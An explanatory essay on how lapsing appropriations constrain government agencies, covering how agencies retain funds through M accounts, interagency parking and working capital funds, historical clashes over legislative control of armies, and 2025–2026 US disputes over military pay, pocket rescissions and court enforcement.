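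Niskanen saw that the Defense Department would be harder to test and probably more important. No private firm does the same job, so he suggested comparing the department with itself at different times or with similar bodies in other places. He also warned that budgets and output alone might not reveal an agency's lowest cost, because an agency with slack makes sure its costs use up its budget. An analyst would have to estimate what the job should cost from the staff, materials and prices involved.

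The Oregon results support the claim that a poor fallback lets an agency obtain more than voters want. Niskanen's prediction of overproduction is weaker because it requires a legislature that reveals its demand and then accepts any offer better than nothing. None of these studies measures what officials want, so whether they seek a larger total budget, slack or an interesting job remains mostly a matter of argument.

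### What a lapse takes from a budget-maximizer

Suppose the bridge agency with costs of 20 obtains 2,500 every year and spends 1,000 on inspections. If unspent money did not lapse, and the legislature never looked at the balance, the agency could save 1,500 a year. After five years it would hold 7,500, three times its annual budget.

With annual money, the balance falls to zero at every deadline. But the agency can ask for 2,500 again next year, because 50 inspections are still worth 2,500 to the legislature, regardless of the agency's costs or cash balance. Over five years it receives 12,500 whether or not its money lapses.

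When unspent funds lapse, the agency spends the 1,500 of slack before the deadline to avoid losing it and to protect next year's budget from the ratchet effect. The money might go to extra staff, new offices or unnecessary inspections. The agency's accounts then show spending of 2,500 on 50 inspections, or 50 each, and the legislature cannot tell that the true cost is 20.

Officials who want slack, meaning money beyond what their agency's work requires, lose more from the year-end deadline than officials who want a large total budget, because they have to spend the slack on whatever they can buy by the end of September.

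The lapse also affects bargaining over next year's budget, in two opposite ways. An agency with 7,500 saved could keep working for years if the legislature refused its request, so it could hold out for a better offer. An agency whose money has lapsed cannot wait, which strengthens the legislature's position. But the legislature also gets no inspections until it votes new money. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, that is the worst fallback for the legislature, because it lets the agency ask for the most.

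Continuing resolutions, which generally hold agencies at last year's funding, work somewhat like Oregon's safety net. They protect Congress only if last year's budget was reasonable. If the agency got 2,400 to carry out 40 inspections last year, falling back to that budget leaves the legislature with no gain, so the agency can get funding for 40 again.

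## How do agencies hold on to resources after the deadline?

When funds lapse, an agency loses permission to commit them but keeps anything it has already bought. In the $100 example, the agency gives up its last $10 on 30 September 2027, but it keeps the new roof, and the boiler will arrive that winter because the contract is still in force. An agency's retained resources are everything it still controls after the deadline, including money, equipment, stocks, contracts and data.

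Suppose an agency receives $100 every year, spends $70 on salaries and running costs, and uses the other $30 each September to buy equipment that lasts ten years. Its unspent balance falls to zero at every deadline, but after ten years it owns equipment that cost $300. If each item loses a tenth of its price every year, the newest purchase is still worth $30, the oldest $3 and the whole collection $165. After that the total stops growing, because each purchase replaces something that has worn out. Annual funding therefore limits the equipment this agency can accumulate to a value of $165. If Congress then appropriates nothing, the agency still owns the equipment but cannot pay anyone to operate it.

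The bridge agency with 1,500 of slack a year could build up drones, vehicles and offices in the same way.

### Equipment and stocks

The bona fide needs rule does little to limit purchases of durable goods, but other rules apply once an agency no longer needs an item. The agency generally has to offer surplus equipment to other federal agencies, and then to states and charities, before selling it to the public. Sale proceeds normally go to the Treasury, but an agency that sells old equipment to replace it with something similar may put the proceeds towards the new purchase. It can then replace a fleet of trucks using less new budget authority than the trucks' full price.

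Auditors usually find excess stocks by comparing what an agency holds with what it uses. GAO kept the Defense Department's supply management on its list of high-risk programmes from 1990 to 2019, partly because the department was buying and storing spare parts it did not need.

Agencies also have good reasons to hold stocks. Buying in bulk is often cheaper, and an army needs ammunition before a war starts. Holding too little can do more harm than holding too much. The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, gave out tens of millions of masks during the 2009 flu pandemic. Its managers spent their limited annual budgets mostly on other things, such as drugs against biological attack, and had not replaced most of the masks when Covid-19 arrived in 2020.

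### Long contracts and advance payments

An agency that signs a contract before the deadline can receive the work for years afterwards. It can also try to pay the supplier early, so that the money leaves the government before it lapses. Congress has generally forbidden payment in advance since 1823, because a supplier that has already been paid has less reason to finish the job. Exceptions allow an agency, for instance, to pay for a subscription in advance or lend a contractor working capital against adequate security.

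Multiyear production contracts are a more important way of binding future budgets. The Pentagon can sign a contract to buy aircraft or submarines for up to five years, although Congress votes the money one year at a time. If Congress later refuses to continue, the government may owe the supplier a cancellation charge. Suppose each year's batch costs $100 and the cancellation charge is $60. Congress then has to choose between paying $60 for nothing and paying $100 for the aircraft, so continuing costs only $40 more than cancelling. A Congress that values the aircraft at only $50 would still buy them.

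Congress requires the Pentagon to get specific approval for its largest multi-year contracts and to show that they will save money. Suppliers can charge less under these contracts because they can buy materials in bulk and plan a steady workload. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's estimated savings mostly fall between 5 and 10 percent. Nobody can check these estimates directly, because once the government has signed a multi-year contract, it can't find out what yearly contracts would have cost.

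### Money with a long or unlimited life

Agencies with no-year money can keep it past the end of the fiscal year without any workaround. The Federal Emergency Management Agency pays for much of its disaster relief from such a fund, since a hurricane may strike in the last week of September and rebuilding can take a decade. Congress can see the balance in budget documents and can cancel it. The government can also close a no-year account after two years without payments if officials decide its purpose is complete.

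Congress can use these powers only if it knows how much money there is. The National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates American spy satellites and whose existence was secret until 1992, had a far larger reserve than Congress realised. In September 1995 the Washington Post reported that the office had built up more than $1 billion in unspent money. Officials later gave the New York Times higher figures, more than $2 billion in January 1996 and about $4 billion in May. The office's budget was secret, but if press estimates of about $6 billion a year were right, $4 billion was about eight months of funding.

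The balance grew because the office received money for its satellite programmes well before it had to pay for the work, a practice officials called forward funding. Satellites take years to build, so this money did not face a one-year deadline. When a programme ran late, its bills came due later, but new appropriations kept arriving. Secrecy inside the office made the balance harder to see, because staff on one programme often knew little about the finances of another.

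The office's managers had a reasonable case for keeping some money in reserve, since stopping work on a half-built satellite for lack of money can cost more than finishing it. But they could not say how much they held, so they are unlikely to have worked out how much they needed. John Deutch, the director of central intelligence, and William Perry, the defense secretary, brought in a new financial chief, and in February 1996 they removed the office's director, Jeffrey Harris, and his deputy, Jimmie Hill.

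The office had also been building a headquarters in Virginia for more than $300 million. In 1994 senators complained that nobody had properly told them about it. When Congress learned of the unspent balance, it could still redirect the money, but it was too late to refuse the building.

### The "M" accounts

Congress created the largest pool of money that agencies could still use after its deadline. From 1956 to 1990, the "M" accounts held money that agencies had promised but not yet paid. Money they had never promised went into another pool at the Treasury, called merged surplus authority, two years after it lapsed. Each pool combined leftovers from all earlier years for the same general purpose, such as buying Air Force aircraft. Agencies could not make new purchases with either pool, but they could use both to pay for old contracts, including cost increases.

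Suppose an agency had $100 for repairs in 1980, signed a $90 contract, and then found that the work would cost $130. Under today's rules it could use the remaining $10 but would have to go to Congress about the other $30. Under the old system it could wait two years and take the $30 from money left over from every repair appropriation since 1956. GAO's *Comments on Use of Current Funds to Pay Overobligations in Expired Accounts* (1992) explains that an agency could avoid breaking the Antideficiency Act by waiting to record the extra cost until the accounts had merged.

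Congress had expected the balances to stay small. According to GAO's *Expired Appropriations* (1991), they grew several times over during the 1980s, when defence spending was rising:

| Combined balances of the Army, Navy and Air Force | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| "M" accounts (promised but not paid) | $2.7 billion | $18.8 billion |
| Merged surplus authority (never promised) | $5.2 billion | $27 billion |

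The Pentagon attributed much of this growth to costlier weapons, which took longer to build and left more bills outstanding. But the services had also failed to carry out the yearly audits that should have removed outdated commitments. The services also used the money more often. Requests from the Navy and the Air Force to cover higher costs on old contracts rose from $56.9 million in 1985 to $559.9 million in 1989. Across the government, GAO's *The Government's Use of 'M' and Merged Surplus Accounts* (1990) counted 1,362 payments of at least $500,000 from the accounts in fiscal 1989, worth $8.1 billion in all.

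Many members of Congress did not know that agencies had access to so much money until the Air Force used about $1 billion of it on the B-1B bomber in 1989. The spending was legal because it paid for changes to the bomber's defensive electronics that fell within the original contract.

GAO examined 18 cases in which the military services used expired money to meet higher costs. Nine were proper. In one, the Navy dismissed a contractor for failing to do the work and used expired money to hire a replacement. Six cases resulted from poor management, such as taking more than two and a half years to agree on the price of a contract change. Three were improper. In the clearest, the Air Force could not afford to test some satellites when it ordered them, so it deliberately left the tests out of the contract and later paid for them with expired money, without asking Congress for more.

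The cases are too few to show how common abuse was, and GAO did not claim they were typical. They do show that the accounts also served a legitimate purpose, since a government that signs long contracts needs some way to pay the final bills.

Congress abolished merged surplus authority in December 1990 and ordered agencies to phase out the "M" accounts by September 1993. The transition rules let agencies first move money out of the surplus pool to cover genuine old costs, and the Pentagon hurried to save what it could. The military services asked for about $2.4 billion and the Pentagon's comptroller approved $1.7 billion, but the Department of Defense's inspector general found that only $846.5 million was justified.

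Most of the disputed money was a single $649 million transfer by the Air Force, according to GAO's *Financial Management* (1993). Officials said the transfer corrected 30 years of errors, because headquarters' totals did not match the bases'. They didn't know which totals were right, so they accepted the bases' figures and took enough from the pool to close the gap.

Congress had also ordered the Pentagon to audit its "M" accounts and cancel any balance that did not match a real debt. The whole audit was due by the end of 1991, but by then the inspector general had reviewed only $5.2 billion of the $18.8 billion. Of the amount reviewed, $2.3 billion had no valid obligation behind it. If the rest was similar, the Pentagon did not owe about $8 billion of the recorded balance. It kept reusing balances before the audit was complete, at least $259 million by July 1992. Congress then required it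 to cancel a dollar for every dollar it reused until the audit was finished.

Contracts remained in force after the accounts that funded them were closed. By September 1991 agencies had reported cancelling about $4 billion in old balances, but officials told GAO that contractors were still working on many of the orders those balances had covered and would have to be paid from new appropriations. The reform took away agencies' old money, but the government could still expect to receive the goods.

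### Parking money with another agency

An agency can also try to hold on to expiring money by placing it with another agency, a practice known as parking. Suppose agency A has $10 left on 28 September and no use for it. It signs an agreement to buy "support services" from agency B and records the $10 as an obligation. In December the two agencies decide what the services will be, and B buys them. If nobody objects, A has carried its annual money over into the following year.

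The Economy Act of 1932 lets agencies buy goods and services from one another, but it includes a rule against using these purchases to keep money past its deadline. If the supplying agency has neither done the work nor signed a contract for it by the time the buying agency's money lapses, the buying agency has to release the money. According to GAO's *Economy Act* (2026), a summary of testimony to Congress, an agency may also buy only what it could legally have bought for itself, and the usual rules on purpose, timing and spending limits still apply.

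But Congress has set up some purchasing offices under other laws, which do not require the ordering agency to release the money at the deadline. An order placed with one of them can remain valid afterwards if it is specific and meets a real need of the year that is ending. In 2007 GAO ruled that some Defense Department orders with GovWorks, a purchasing office run by the Interior Department, were too vague to count as obligations. GovWorks had used the money for contracts after it had lapsed, which GAO treated as improper parking. Such cases come to light only when somebody reads the order and compares its date with that of the eventual contract.

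The usual argument for these agreements is strong. An agency that needs a few lawyers or a small computer system can borrow another's expertise instead of building its own, and an office that buys for many agencies can negotiate lower prices. *Trust Us, It's An Interagency Agreement*, a commentary on the legal news site Mondaq, accepts that the agreements can reduce duplication but raises the main objection, that Congress may lose track of how agencies use the money. An agreement large enough to change what an appropriation pays for starts to look like a transfer, which usually needs Congress's permission.

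### The Pentagon and the National Institutes of Health

That objection became a public dispute on 3 September 2026, when Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, announced that the Pentagon had signed an agreement that could give it access to billions of dollars meant for medical research. Congress had voted the money for the infectious disease institute at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency. According to the committee Democrats' *Defense Officials Attempt to Raid NIH Funds to Cover Department of Defense Activities* (2026), NIH officials disclosed the agreement only when the Democrats pressed them. DeLauro demanded that the government end the agreement, which she linked to the cost of the war with Iran.

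This was an accusation by one party. Gould (2026), in *House Democrat Says the Pentagon Sought NIH Funds for Defense Use*, noted that DeLauro had not said whether NIH had signed the agreement and had called the episode an "attempt". It was also unclear how much money the Pentagon wanted, which part of the department would get it and what it would buy.

The institute's annual budget is about $7 billion, according to *'Outrageous': Pentagon Secretly Working to Divert Billions From National Institutes of Health*, a report on the progressive news site Common Dreams. Losing billions would severely hurt the institute, but even the full $7 billion would be less than 1 percent of the $1.1 trillion military budget the administration is seeking. A spokesperson defended the agreement as a way for several agencies to respond together to public health emergencies, such as the recent Ebola outbreak.

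If the agreement rests on the Economy Act, it is a poor way to hold on to money. Any annual NIH money that the Pentagon had not used or put under contract by the end of the fiscal year, 27 days after the accusation, would have lapsed. The Pentagon would also have had to spend the money on the kind of research Congress had voted it for. The agreement could still help to pay for a war indirectly. The Pentagon already runs programmes to develop drugs and vaccines against biological threats, and if NIH paid for some of that work, the Pentagon would have more of its own money for other things.

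A House Appropriations subcommittee held a hearing on the Economy Act on 15 September. The committee's *Oversight Hearing* (2026) lists Shirley Jones of GAO and Dominick Fiorentino of the Congressional Research Service as witnesses. According to a summary published by Mondaq, they testified that nobody has comprehensive data on how many Economy Act agreements agencies make, what they cost or how well they work. Republicans defended the Pentagon's agreement as lawful, consistent with long practice and possibly more efficient. Democrats argued that such agreements let officials get around Congress's decisions about where money should go. Members of both parties were interested in requiring agencies to report more.

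Without data, Republicans cannot show that the agreements usually save money, Democrats cannot show how often agencies misuse them, and Congress has no figure for how much money agencies park each September.

### Revolving and working capital funds

A revolving fund works like a business inside the government. Congress provides starting money, which the fund uses to buy fuel, repair equipment or run computers for other offices. Those offices pay from their own appropriations, and the fund uses the payments to keep operating. A working capital fund is a common type that supplies shared services within a department. Most revolving funds do not lapse, because they need money on hand to keep supplying other offices when a new fiscal year begins in October.

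An office cannot extend the life of its annual money simply by depositing it in such a fund, because it has to order something it needs that year. But the fund can accumulate money through its prices. If offices buy $1,000 of services a year and the fund charges them 3 percent too much, it gains $30 a year that no longer has a deadline, or $150 over five years. The main safeguard is that the fund must break even over time. Pentagon funds are meant to lower their prices after a surplus and raise them after a loss, though a manager who wants a reserve can keep prices high by forecasting high costs.

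In the 1980s the Air Force's stock fund, which supplied fuel to the rest of the service, charged customers too little and ran short of cash. The Air Force filled the gap with $238 million from an "M" account, which held expired appropriations. In effect, the expired money subsidized the squadrons' fuel, and auditors took several years to discover the link. GAO reported that the service lacked the documents to justify the transfer, and Congress ordered it to pay the money back.

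Because Congress openly allows the Justice Department's fund to collect leftover appropriations, officials there did not need to disguise savings as purchases.

### Income of an agency's own

Some agencies collect money from the public through fees, fines or sales, and some armies abroad run businesses. American law normally requires officials to deposit money they receive for the government in the Treasury, and an agency may not add to its appropriation from outside sources without Congress's permission. Otherwise it could replace any money that Congress refused to give it.

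Congress does let agencies keep fees when the people who use a service can reasonably pay for it. Fees cover nearly all the costs of US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which handles applications for visas and citizenship. This protects the agency from late budgets but leaves it short of money when applications fall. When the pandemic cut applications in 2020, it planned to send more than 13,000 staff home without pay. It cancelled the plan only after applications recovered and it had cut other spending. An agency that relies on fees needs a reserve even more than one with an annual appropriation.

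The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010 to police lenders, has an even more independent source of funding. Its director decides how much it needs, up to a legal cap, and requests that sum from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Unspent money does not expire, and the Bureau can invest it. In fiscal 2024 the cap was about $785 million, or 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

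Supporters wanted to shield the Bureau from banks that might persuade Congress to cut its funding. Critics argued that Congress had given away its power over spending, and lenders challenged the arrangement in a case that reached the Supreme Court. The Court upheld it 7–2 in 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it. Under that reasoning, Congress does not have to vote the money every year. The Constitution sets a time limit only on appropriations for the army, which may last no more than two years.

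Congress still sets the cap by law. In 2025 it cut the cap to 6.5 percent in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which also gave the Pentagon its extra money.

In February 2025 Russell Vought, whom President Trump had made acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, used the agency's reserve as a reason to turn down new funding. He told the Federal Reserve that the Bureau needed no money for the next quarter because its balance of about $712 million was already excessive. Niskanen's model, in which officials try to maximize their budgets, predicts that he would have asked for as much as the cap allowed.

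## What happens when an executive or an army will not accept the limit?

When legislatures first put time limits on spending, they feared a ruler who would spend without asking them, above all on soldiers. Russell Vought, by contrast, turned down money for an agency.

In 1685 Parliament granted James II of England the main taxes for life. These brought in about £2 million a year, and he roughly doubled his army to nearly 20,000 men. When members of Parliament objected to the Catholic officers he had appointed, he sent the members home and never called them back.

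After James fled in 1688, Parliament gave his successors, William III and Mary II, the customs duties for only four years and voted the army's money one year at a time. Sir Joseph Williamson, a member of the Commons, explained why in 1690: "When princes have not needed money, they have not needed us."

Parliament also put a time limit on military discipline. The Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Under ordinary law, officers could not court-martial soldiers for mutiny at home in peacetime. After a regiment mutinied at Ipswich in March 1689, Parliament passed a Mutiny Act that allowed courts martial for about seven months. It renewed the act almost every year until 1879.

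Parliament controlled the army more effectively through money than through the Mutiny Act. It let the Act lapse between 1698 and 1702, and the army carried on without it. But when the Commons decided after a war with France to pay for only 7,000 men in England, all native-born, William III had to send home his Dutch guards.

### The two-year limit in the US Constitution

The US Constitution turned the English custom into a rule. Congress may raise armies, but it may not appropriate money for them for longer than two years. Alexander Hamilton defended the clause in *Federalist* No. 26 (1787), a newspaper essay in favour of ratification. He argued that Congress would have to vote in public, at least every two years, on whether to keep an army. He thought that building an army large enough to threaten liberty would take time, so its supporters would have to win repeated votes through several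 elections while the opposition warned the public.

In Federalist No. 41, James Madison answered critics who preferred Britain's yearly votes on army funding. He argued that only custom kept Parliament to one year at a time and that it could vote funds for ten, whereas Congress could never go beyond two. The Constitution set no such limit for the navy, and Madison remarked that a government could not turn ships against its own people's liberties.

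Government lawyers later narrowed the clause. In 1904 the solicitor general advised that it covers only money to "raise and support" armies in a strict sense, not money for the weapons they use. The attorney general relied on that opinion in 1948 to approve Air Force aircraft funds that would stay available until spent. On this reading Congress can give the Pentagon five-year money for munitions, as it did in 2025, but not for soldiers' pay. An 1861 law also lets the armed services order food, fuel, clothing and transport for the current year before Congress has appropriated anything.

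### Prussia without a budget

The clause relies on an army shrinking if the legislature refuses to pay for it. Between 1862 and 1866 the Prussian legislature refused to pay, but the army kept its new strength and won two wars.

Prussia's constitution required the king, the upper house and the elected lower house to agree on a budget law every year. From 1860 Wilhelm I, first as regent and then as king, raised the army's yearly intake of recruits from about 40,000 to 63,000 and insisted on three years' service. The liberal majority in the lower house at first funded the changes provisionally. On 23 September 1862 the house removed their whole cost from the budget by 308 votes to 11. Wilhelm considered abdicating, but instead made Otto von Bismarck his chief minister.

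Bismarck argued that the constitution had a gap. It required all three parties to agree on a budget but had no rule for what should happen if they did not. Since the state could not stop, he said, the king had to keep spending as he thought necessary. A separate article helped him more than this argument did, because it kept existing taxes in force until a new law changed them. The lower house could therefore refuse to approve spending but could not cut off revenue, which grew with the economy.

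The lower house refused every budget for four years. In January 1864 it also rejected a loan for a war against Denmark, and the government paid for the war from surpluses and reserves. In 1865, with a war against Austria in prospect, the government raised about 13 million thalers by selling its rights over a railway company. The army defeated Austria at Königgrätz on 3 July 1866. Two months later the lower house voted, by 230 to 75, to approve the four years' spending retrospectively. Bismarck had asked for this vote, which suggests that he did not think his theory of the gap was enough to justify the spending.

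Bismarck had revenue that did not depend on a yearly vote, and the tax collectors and officers obeyed the king. The deputies had nobody to enforce their refusal, and after the victory few voters wanted them to keep refusing.

The United States today is closer to Bismarck's Prussia than to England after 1689 in that federal taxes stay in force without a yearly vote. If Congress appropriates nothing for an army, the government still has the cash to pay it. Only the law, and the officials who follow it, prevent the executive from spending that cash.

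### Army laws that outlasted the legislature

After 1866 Bismarck avoided more yearly fights over the army budget. The North German Confederation, which Prussia led, fixed the army's peacetime strength at 1 percent of the population and its budget at 225 thalers a soldier until 1874. The government of the new German Empire then asked for a permanent law. The Reichstag, the elected national parliament, compromised by setting the army's strength at 401,659 men, not counting officers, for seven years.

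Deputies were then elected for three years, so a party that won the next election still could not reduce the army. The Reichstag went on voting yearly budgets, but it had to pay for the number of men already fixed by law. When the law came up for renewal in 1886, the deputies offered three years. Bismarck dissolved the Reichstag, campaigned on the danger of war with France, and won a majority that gave him seven. In 1893 the Reichstag cut the period to five years, which by then was also the length of its term.

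These laws loosened the limit but did not remove it, because the generals could not exceed the agreed number of soldiers and each increase needed a new vote. Supporters of the laws also argued that an army that trained conscripts for three years could not plan if its size might change every year.

### Armies with an income of their own

Chile's armed forces could buy weapons without a vote in Congress. A secret law of 1958 reserved part of the country's copper revenue for military purchases. Under Augusto Pinochet's military government, the share became 10 percent of the export sales of Codelco, the state copper company, with a guaranteed minimum. Congress voted the ordinary defence budget, which paid for salaries and running costs, but had no say over the copper money. The amount depended on the world price of copper, regardless of the threats Chile faced, and exceeded $1 billion in some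 years during the boom of the 2000s. Chile bought American fighter jets, German tanks and new submarines.

The law shut the legislature out of the purchases, but civilian ministers in the elected government still had to sign them. In 2015 journalists exposed army officers who had stolen copper money with false invoices. Congress repealed the law in 2019, 29 years after the dictatorship ended, and moved weapons purchases into a fund with multi-year plans.

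Myanmar's army has not depended entirely on parliament for money. It owns two conglomerates with interests in mining, banking and beer, and a law that the ruling generals made in 2011 allows the commander-in-chief to spend a special fund without answering to parliament. The army overthrew the elected government in 2021. Because of the army's businesses, parliament could not have stopped the generals just by withholding a budget, though the businesses alone do not explain the coup.

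### Paying American troops without an appropriation

The Pentagon has money left over from earlier appropriations. On 1 October 2025 the US government shut down because Congress had not passed new ones. The shutdown lasted 43 days, the longest in US history, according to NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown*. Soldiers' pay comes from annual accounts, which had lapsed on 30 September, and the next payday was 15 October. Congress had passed separate bills to pay the troops in earlier shutdowns. This time Republican leaders chose not to hold a vote, although veterans in their party wanted one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Limited Pushback Gives Trump Path to Full Defense Budget Control* (2025).

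President Trump ordered the Pentagon to pay the troops with about $8 billion it had found in unspent research and development money. That money was available for two years, so it had not lapsed. Half a month's military pay cost about $6.5 billion, so the $8 billion could cover little more than one payday.

In Roll Call's *Trump’s military pay move puts Congress in the back seat on spending*, a senior official defended the decision, saying that Congress had always meant the military to stay fully funded and that research needs personnel, which gave the money a "reasonable, logical relationship" to pay. On this view, the decision did not breach the Antideficiency Act, which bars spending without an appropriation, because money was plainly available and only its purpose was in question. Trump also relied on his duty as commander in chief to defend the country.

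Critics replied that federal law allows agencies to use an appropriation only for the purpose Congress set. David Super, a law professor at Georgetown, said the appropriations process would be "essentially meaningless" if a president could ignore that rule. William Hoagland, a former Republican budget aide in the Senate, thought even President Nixon's defiance of Congress was minor by comparison.

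The dispute is over whether the Pentagon can pay soldiers from a research account when their own account is empty. GAO has long held that if Congress provides money for a specific item, an agency may not pay for that item from another account, even after the specific money runs out. The administration argued that no personnel account existed for October, so the Pentagon had to find the money elsewhere. But if an empty account justified using other funds, Congress could never withhold soldiers' pay while the Pentagon had other money left. The Constitution's two-year clause exists so that Congress can withhold that pay, which makes the critics' reading more convincing.

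The clause did restrict the Pentagon a little. Many people had expected the Pentagon to cover pay with the extra money from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, but that money was available for five years, which Roll Call describes as a constitutional obstacle. The Pentagon still drew on the same law for the 31 October payday, using money that Congress had voted for housing allowances.

No legislator wanted to stop the troops' pay. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, doubted that Trump had the legal authority but said everybody wanted the troops to be paid. It is also hard to see who could have sued, since a plaintiff has to show an injury and the soldiers had been paid.

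### Withholding money until it lapses

A president who wants to spend less than Congress voted can make use of the date when the money expires. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974 after Nixon refused to spend money on programmes he disliked. Under the act, a president who wants to cancel money must send Congress a request, and may withhold the money for 45 days of session while Congress considers it. If Congress does not pass a bill to cancel the money, the president must release it.

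The act has no explicit rule for a request that arrives fewer than 45 days before the money lapses, a manoeuvre known as a pocket rescission. The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) describes how this timing reverses the effect of inaction. If Congress does nothing about a request sent in June, the agency gets to spend the money, but if the request comes in late September, the money lapses.

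| Date of request | Sum | Days left in the fiscal year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2025 | $9.4 billion | 119 | Congress cancelled about $9 billion in July |
| 29 August 2025 | $4.9 billion | 32 | The money lapsed without a vote |
| 25 September 2026 | $810 million | 5 | Most of the money lapsed without a vote, and several groups sued |

The 2025 pocket rescission was the first in almost 50 years and covered foreign aid. The 2026 request covered domestic programmes, mainly services for refugees and for children who entered the country alone, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*. The White House sent it nine days after the House announced it would not meet again until November.

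An agency that had been spending steadily would have little left by 25 September, so the manoeuvre works only if someone has slowed the spending first. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, accused OMB of deliberately withholding the funds for months.

OMB can hold back money through apportionment, which was designed to stop agencies from spending too fast. Lawfare's *Trump Is Usurping Congress's Power of the Purse*, by a former senior career official at OMB, describes how the method developed. In July 2019 his superiors told him to hold military aid to Ukraine. After the Pentagon confirmed that it could still commit the money before it lapsed, he signed a pause that ran only until 5 August. OMB's leaders then gave a political appointee the power to sign, and he extended the hold several times. From 20 August the documents omitted the Pentagon's assurance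 because the Pentagon would not repeat it. The hold ended on 12 September.

OMB's 2025 guidance allows much longer pauses, including delays to bring a programme into line with the administration's policy. Agencies normally leave less than 1 percent of some accounts uncommitted, as a margin against overspending. The former official warns that if OMB may delay spending until the deadline passes, Congress can set a maximum for a programme's spending but not a minimum.

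### Is withholding until the lapse lawful?

OMB argues that the act lets a president withhold money for 45 days after any request, with no exception for the end of the year, and that an appropriation that lapses during those 45 days does so under the deadline Congress set. Vought and Mark Paoletta, OMB's general counsel, also argue that the act is unconstitutional, because presidents have an older power to leave money unspent and a duty to see that agencies spend efficiently.

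GAO takes the opposite view. Under the act, money that the president has asked to cancel "shall be made available for obligation unless" Congress passes a bill within the 45 days. Lapsed money is not available, so GAO concludes that the president must release the money while the agency still has time to use it. GAO's *What is a “Pocket Rescission” and is It Legal?* explained this in August 2025, before the first of Trump's two pocket rescissions, and GAO repeated its finding on 29 September 2026.

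Other critics object that OMB withheld money in the months before the request. The act requires a president to tell Congress about any delay in spending, and allows delays only for a few reasons, such as emergencies or savings from greater efficiency. In Talking Points Memo's *Russ Vought Insists He Has a Neat Trick to Override Congress*, Devin O'Connor of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, called a September request "more like a confession of a crime", because it showed that OMB had been holding the money back without telling Congress. Vought and Paoletta accepted, in letters to Congress and GAO during Trump's first term, that a president may not delay spending merely because he disagrees with a programme.

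GAO has the better reading of the text. On OMB's reading, a president could cancel any annual programme by slowing its spending and sending a request in September, and the rule that money must be released after 45 days would bind only presidents who sent their requests earlier. It would be odd for Congress to write the act that way, since it passed the act to stop Nixon from doing much the same thing. OMB has a stronger argument about who may enforce the act.

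Critics of the spending disagree about the manoeuvre. Two conservative House Republicans, Chip Roy and Scott Perry, praised the 2026 cuts. The libertarian Cato Institute also called the programmes wasteful, but argued in *Republicans Should Cut Waste While Avoiding Pocket Rescissions* that a Democratic president could use the same method against defence or immigration enforcement. It noted that the administration had cut eleven times as much by asking Congress in June 2025, and that nobody could challenge those cuts in court.

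### Who can enforce the rules?

GAO can investigate and publish its findings, but the executive does not accept that they are binding. By early 2026 GAO had found that the second Trump administration had unlawfully withheld money from at least six programmes or agencies, including the National Institutes of Health and Head Start, an early education programme for poor children. OMB repeatedly told agencies to disregard GAO's conclusions. GAO issued its finding on the Ukraine hold in January 2020, four months after the hold had ended.

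The head of GAO may also sue to make the president release money. In the act's first 50 years GAO sued once, in 1975, over housing money, and dropped the case after the government released the money. The prospect of a lawsuit might deter a president even if the case never reaches a judge, but GAO's findings in 2025 did not prevent the second pocket rescission in 2026.

Criminal penalties have been used even less. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute officials under the Antideficiency Act, and it appears never to have done so. Agencies have reprimanded officials for overspending. The risk of a reprimand may keep an ordinary budget officer careful, but it gives little protection against an order from the White House.

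In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in *Train v. City of New York*, that the Nixon administration could not hand out less money for sewage works than Congress had required. The outcome was less clear in 2019, when Congress gave President Trump $1.375 billion for a wall on the Mexican border, far less than he wanted. He announced that he would raise the total to as much as $8.1 billion by drawing on other sources, including military accounts. Lower courts ruled against parts of the plan, but the Supreme Court let construction continue, and President Biden ended the project before the justices could decide the case.

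In September 2025 a district judge ordered the government to spend foreign aid that Trump was withholding. The Supreme Court suspended the order four days before the deadline, and the money lapsed. The unsigned decision gave weight to the president's role in foreign affairs and found it likely that the Impoundment Control Act barred aid groups from bringing such suits. The court did not decide whether the withholding was legal. GAO may be the only party that can sue to enforce the act, and it has done so once.

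The 2026 cases test whether others can sue on different grounds. Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026) describes suits by seven states, an association whose members run education programmes for migrant families, and housing groups. The housing groups acted fastest. According to the National Urban League's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the government cancelled $56.1 million of the $57.5 million that Congress had voted for advice to homebuyers and tenants. The complaint presents the cut as punishment for the groups' opinions, so the case is about free speech as well as the budget.

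On the evening of 30 September 2026, Judge Jia Cobb suspended that night's deadline for the housing money (Hood-Nuño, 2026, *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*). She wanted to keep the groups from losing the money for good before the government had replied, and she did not decide who was right. The government objected that a court cannot override a deadline set by Congress (Miller, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump's efforts to cut $56M in housing funding*). Courts have generally held that they can keep an appropriation available if someone sues before it lapses. Without that power, any president could win such a case by waiting for the money to lapse.

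Courts have also disagreed about grants already awarded. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review an order protecting researchers whose grants the government had cancelled over links to diversity programmes. Free speech claims can go to ordinary federal courts, while claims about broken grant agreements belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money years later but seldom saves a project, according to the Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026). A different appeals court had lifted an injunction against the presidential orders behind the cancellations. On 3 December another appeals court refused to suspend a ruling that in effect bars the government from ending grants only because the president's priorities have changed, according to Ferrarin (2026), in *1st Circ. Won't Halt Mass. Ruling Foiling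 Grant Terminations*.

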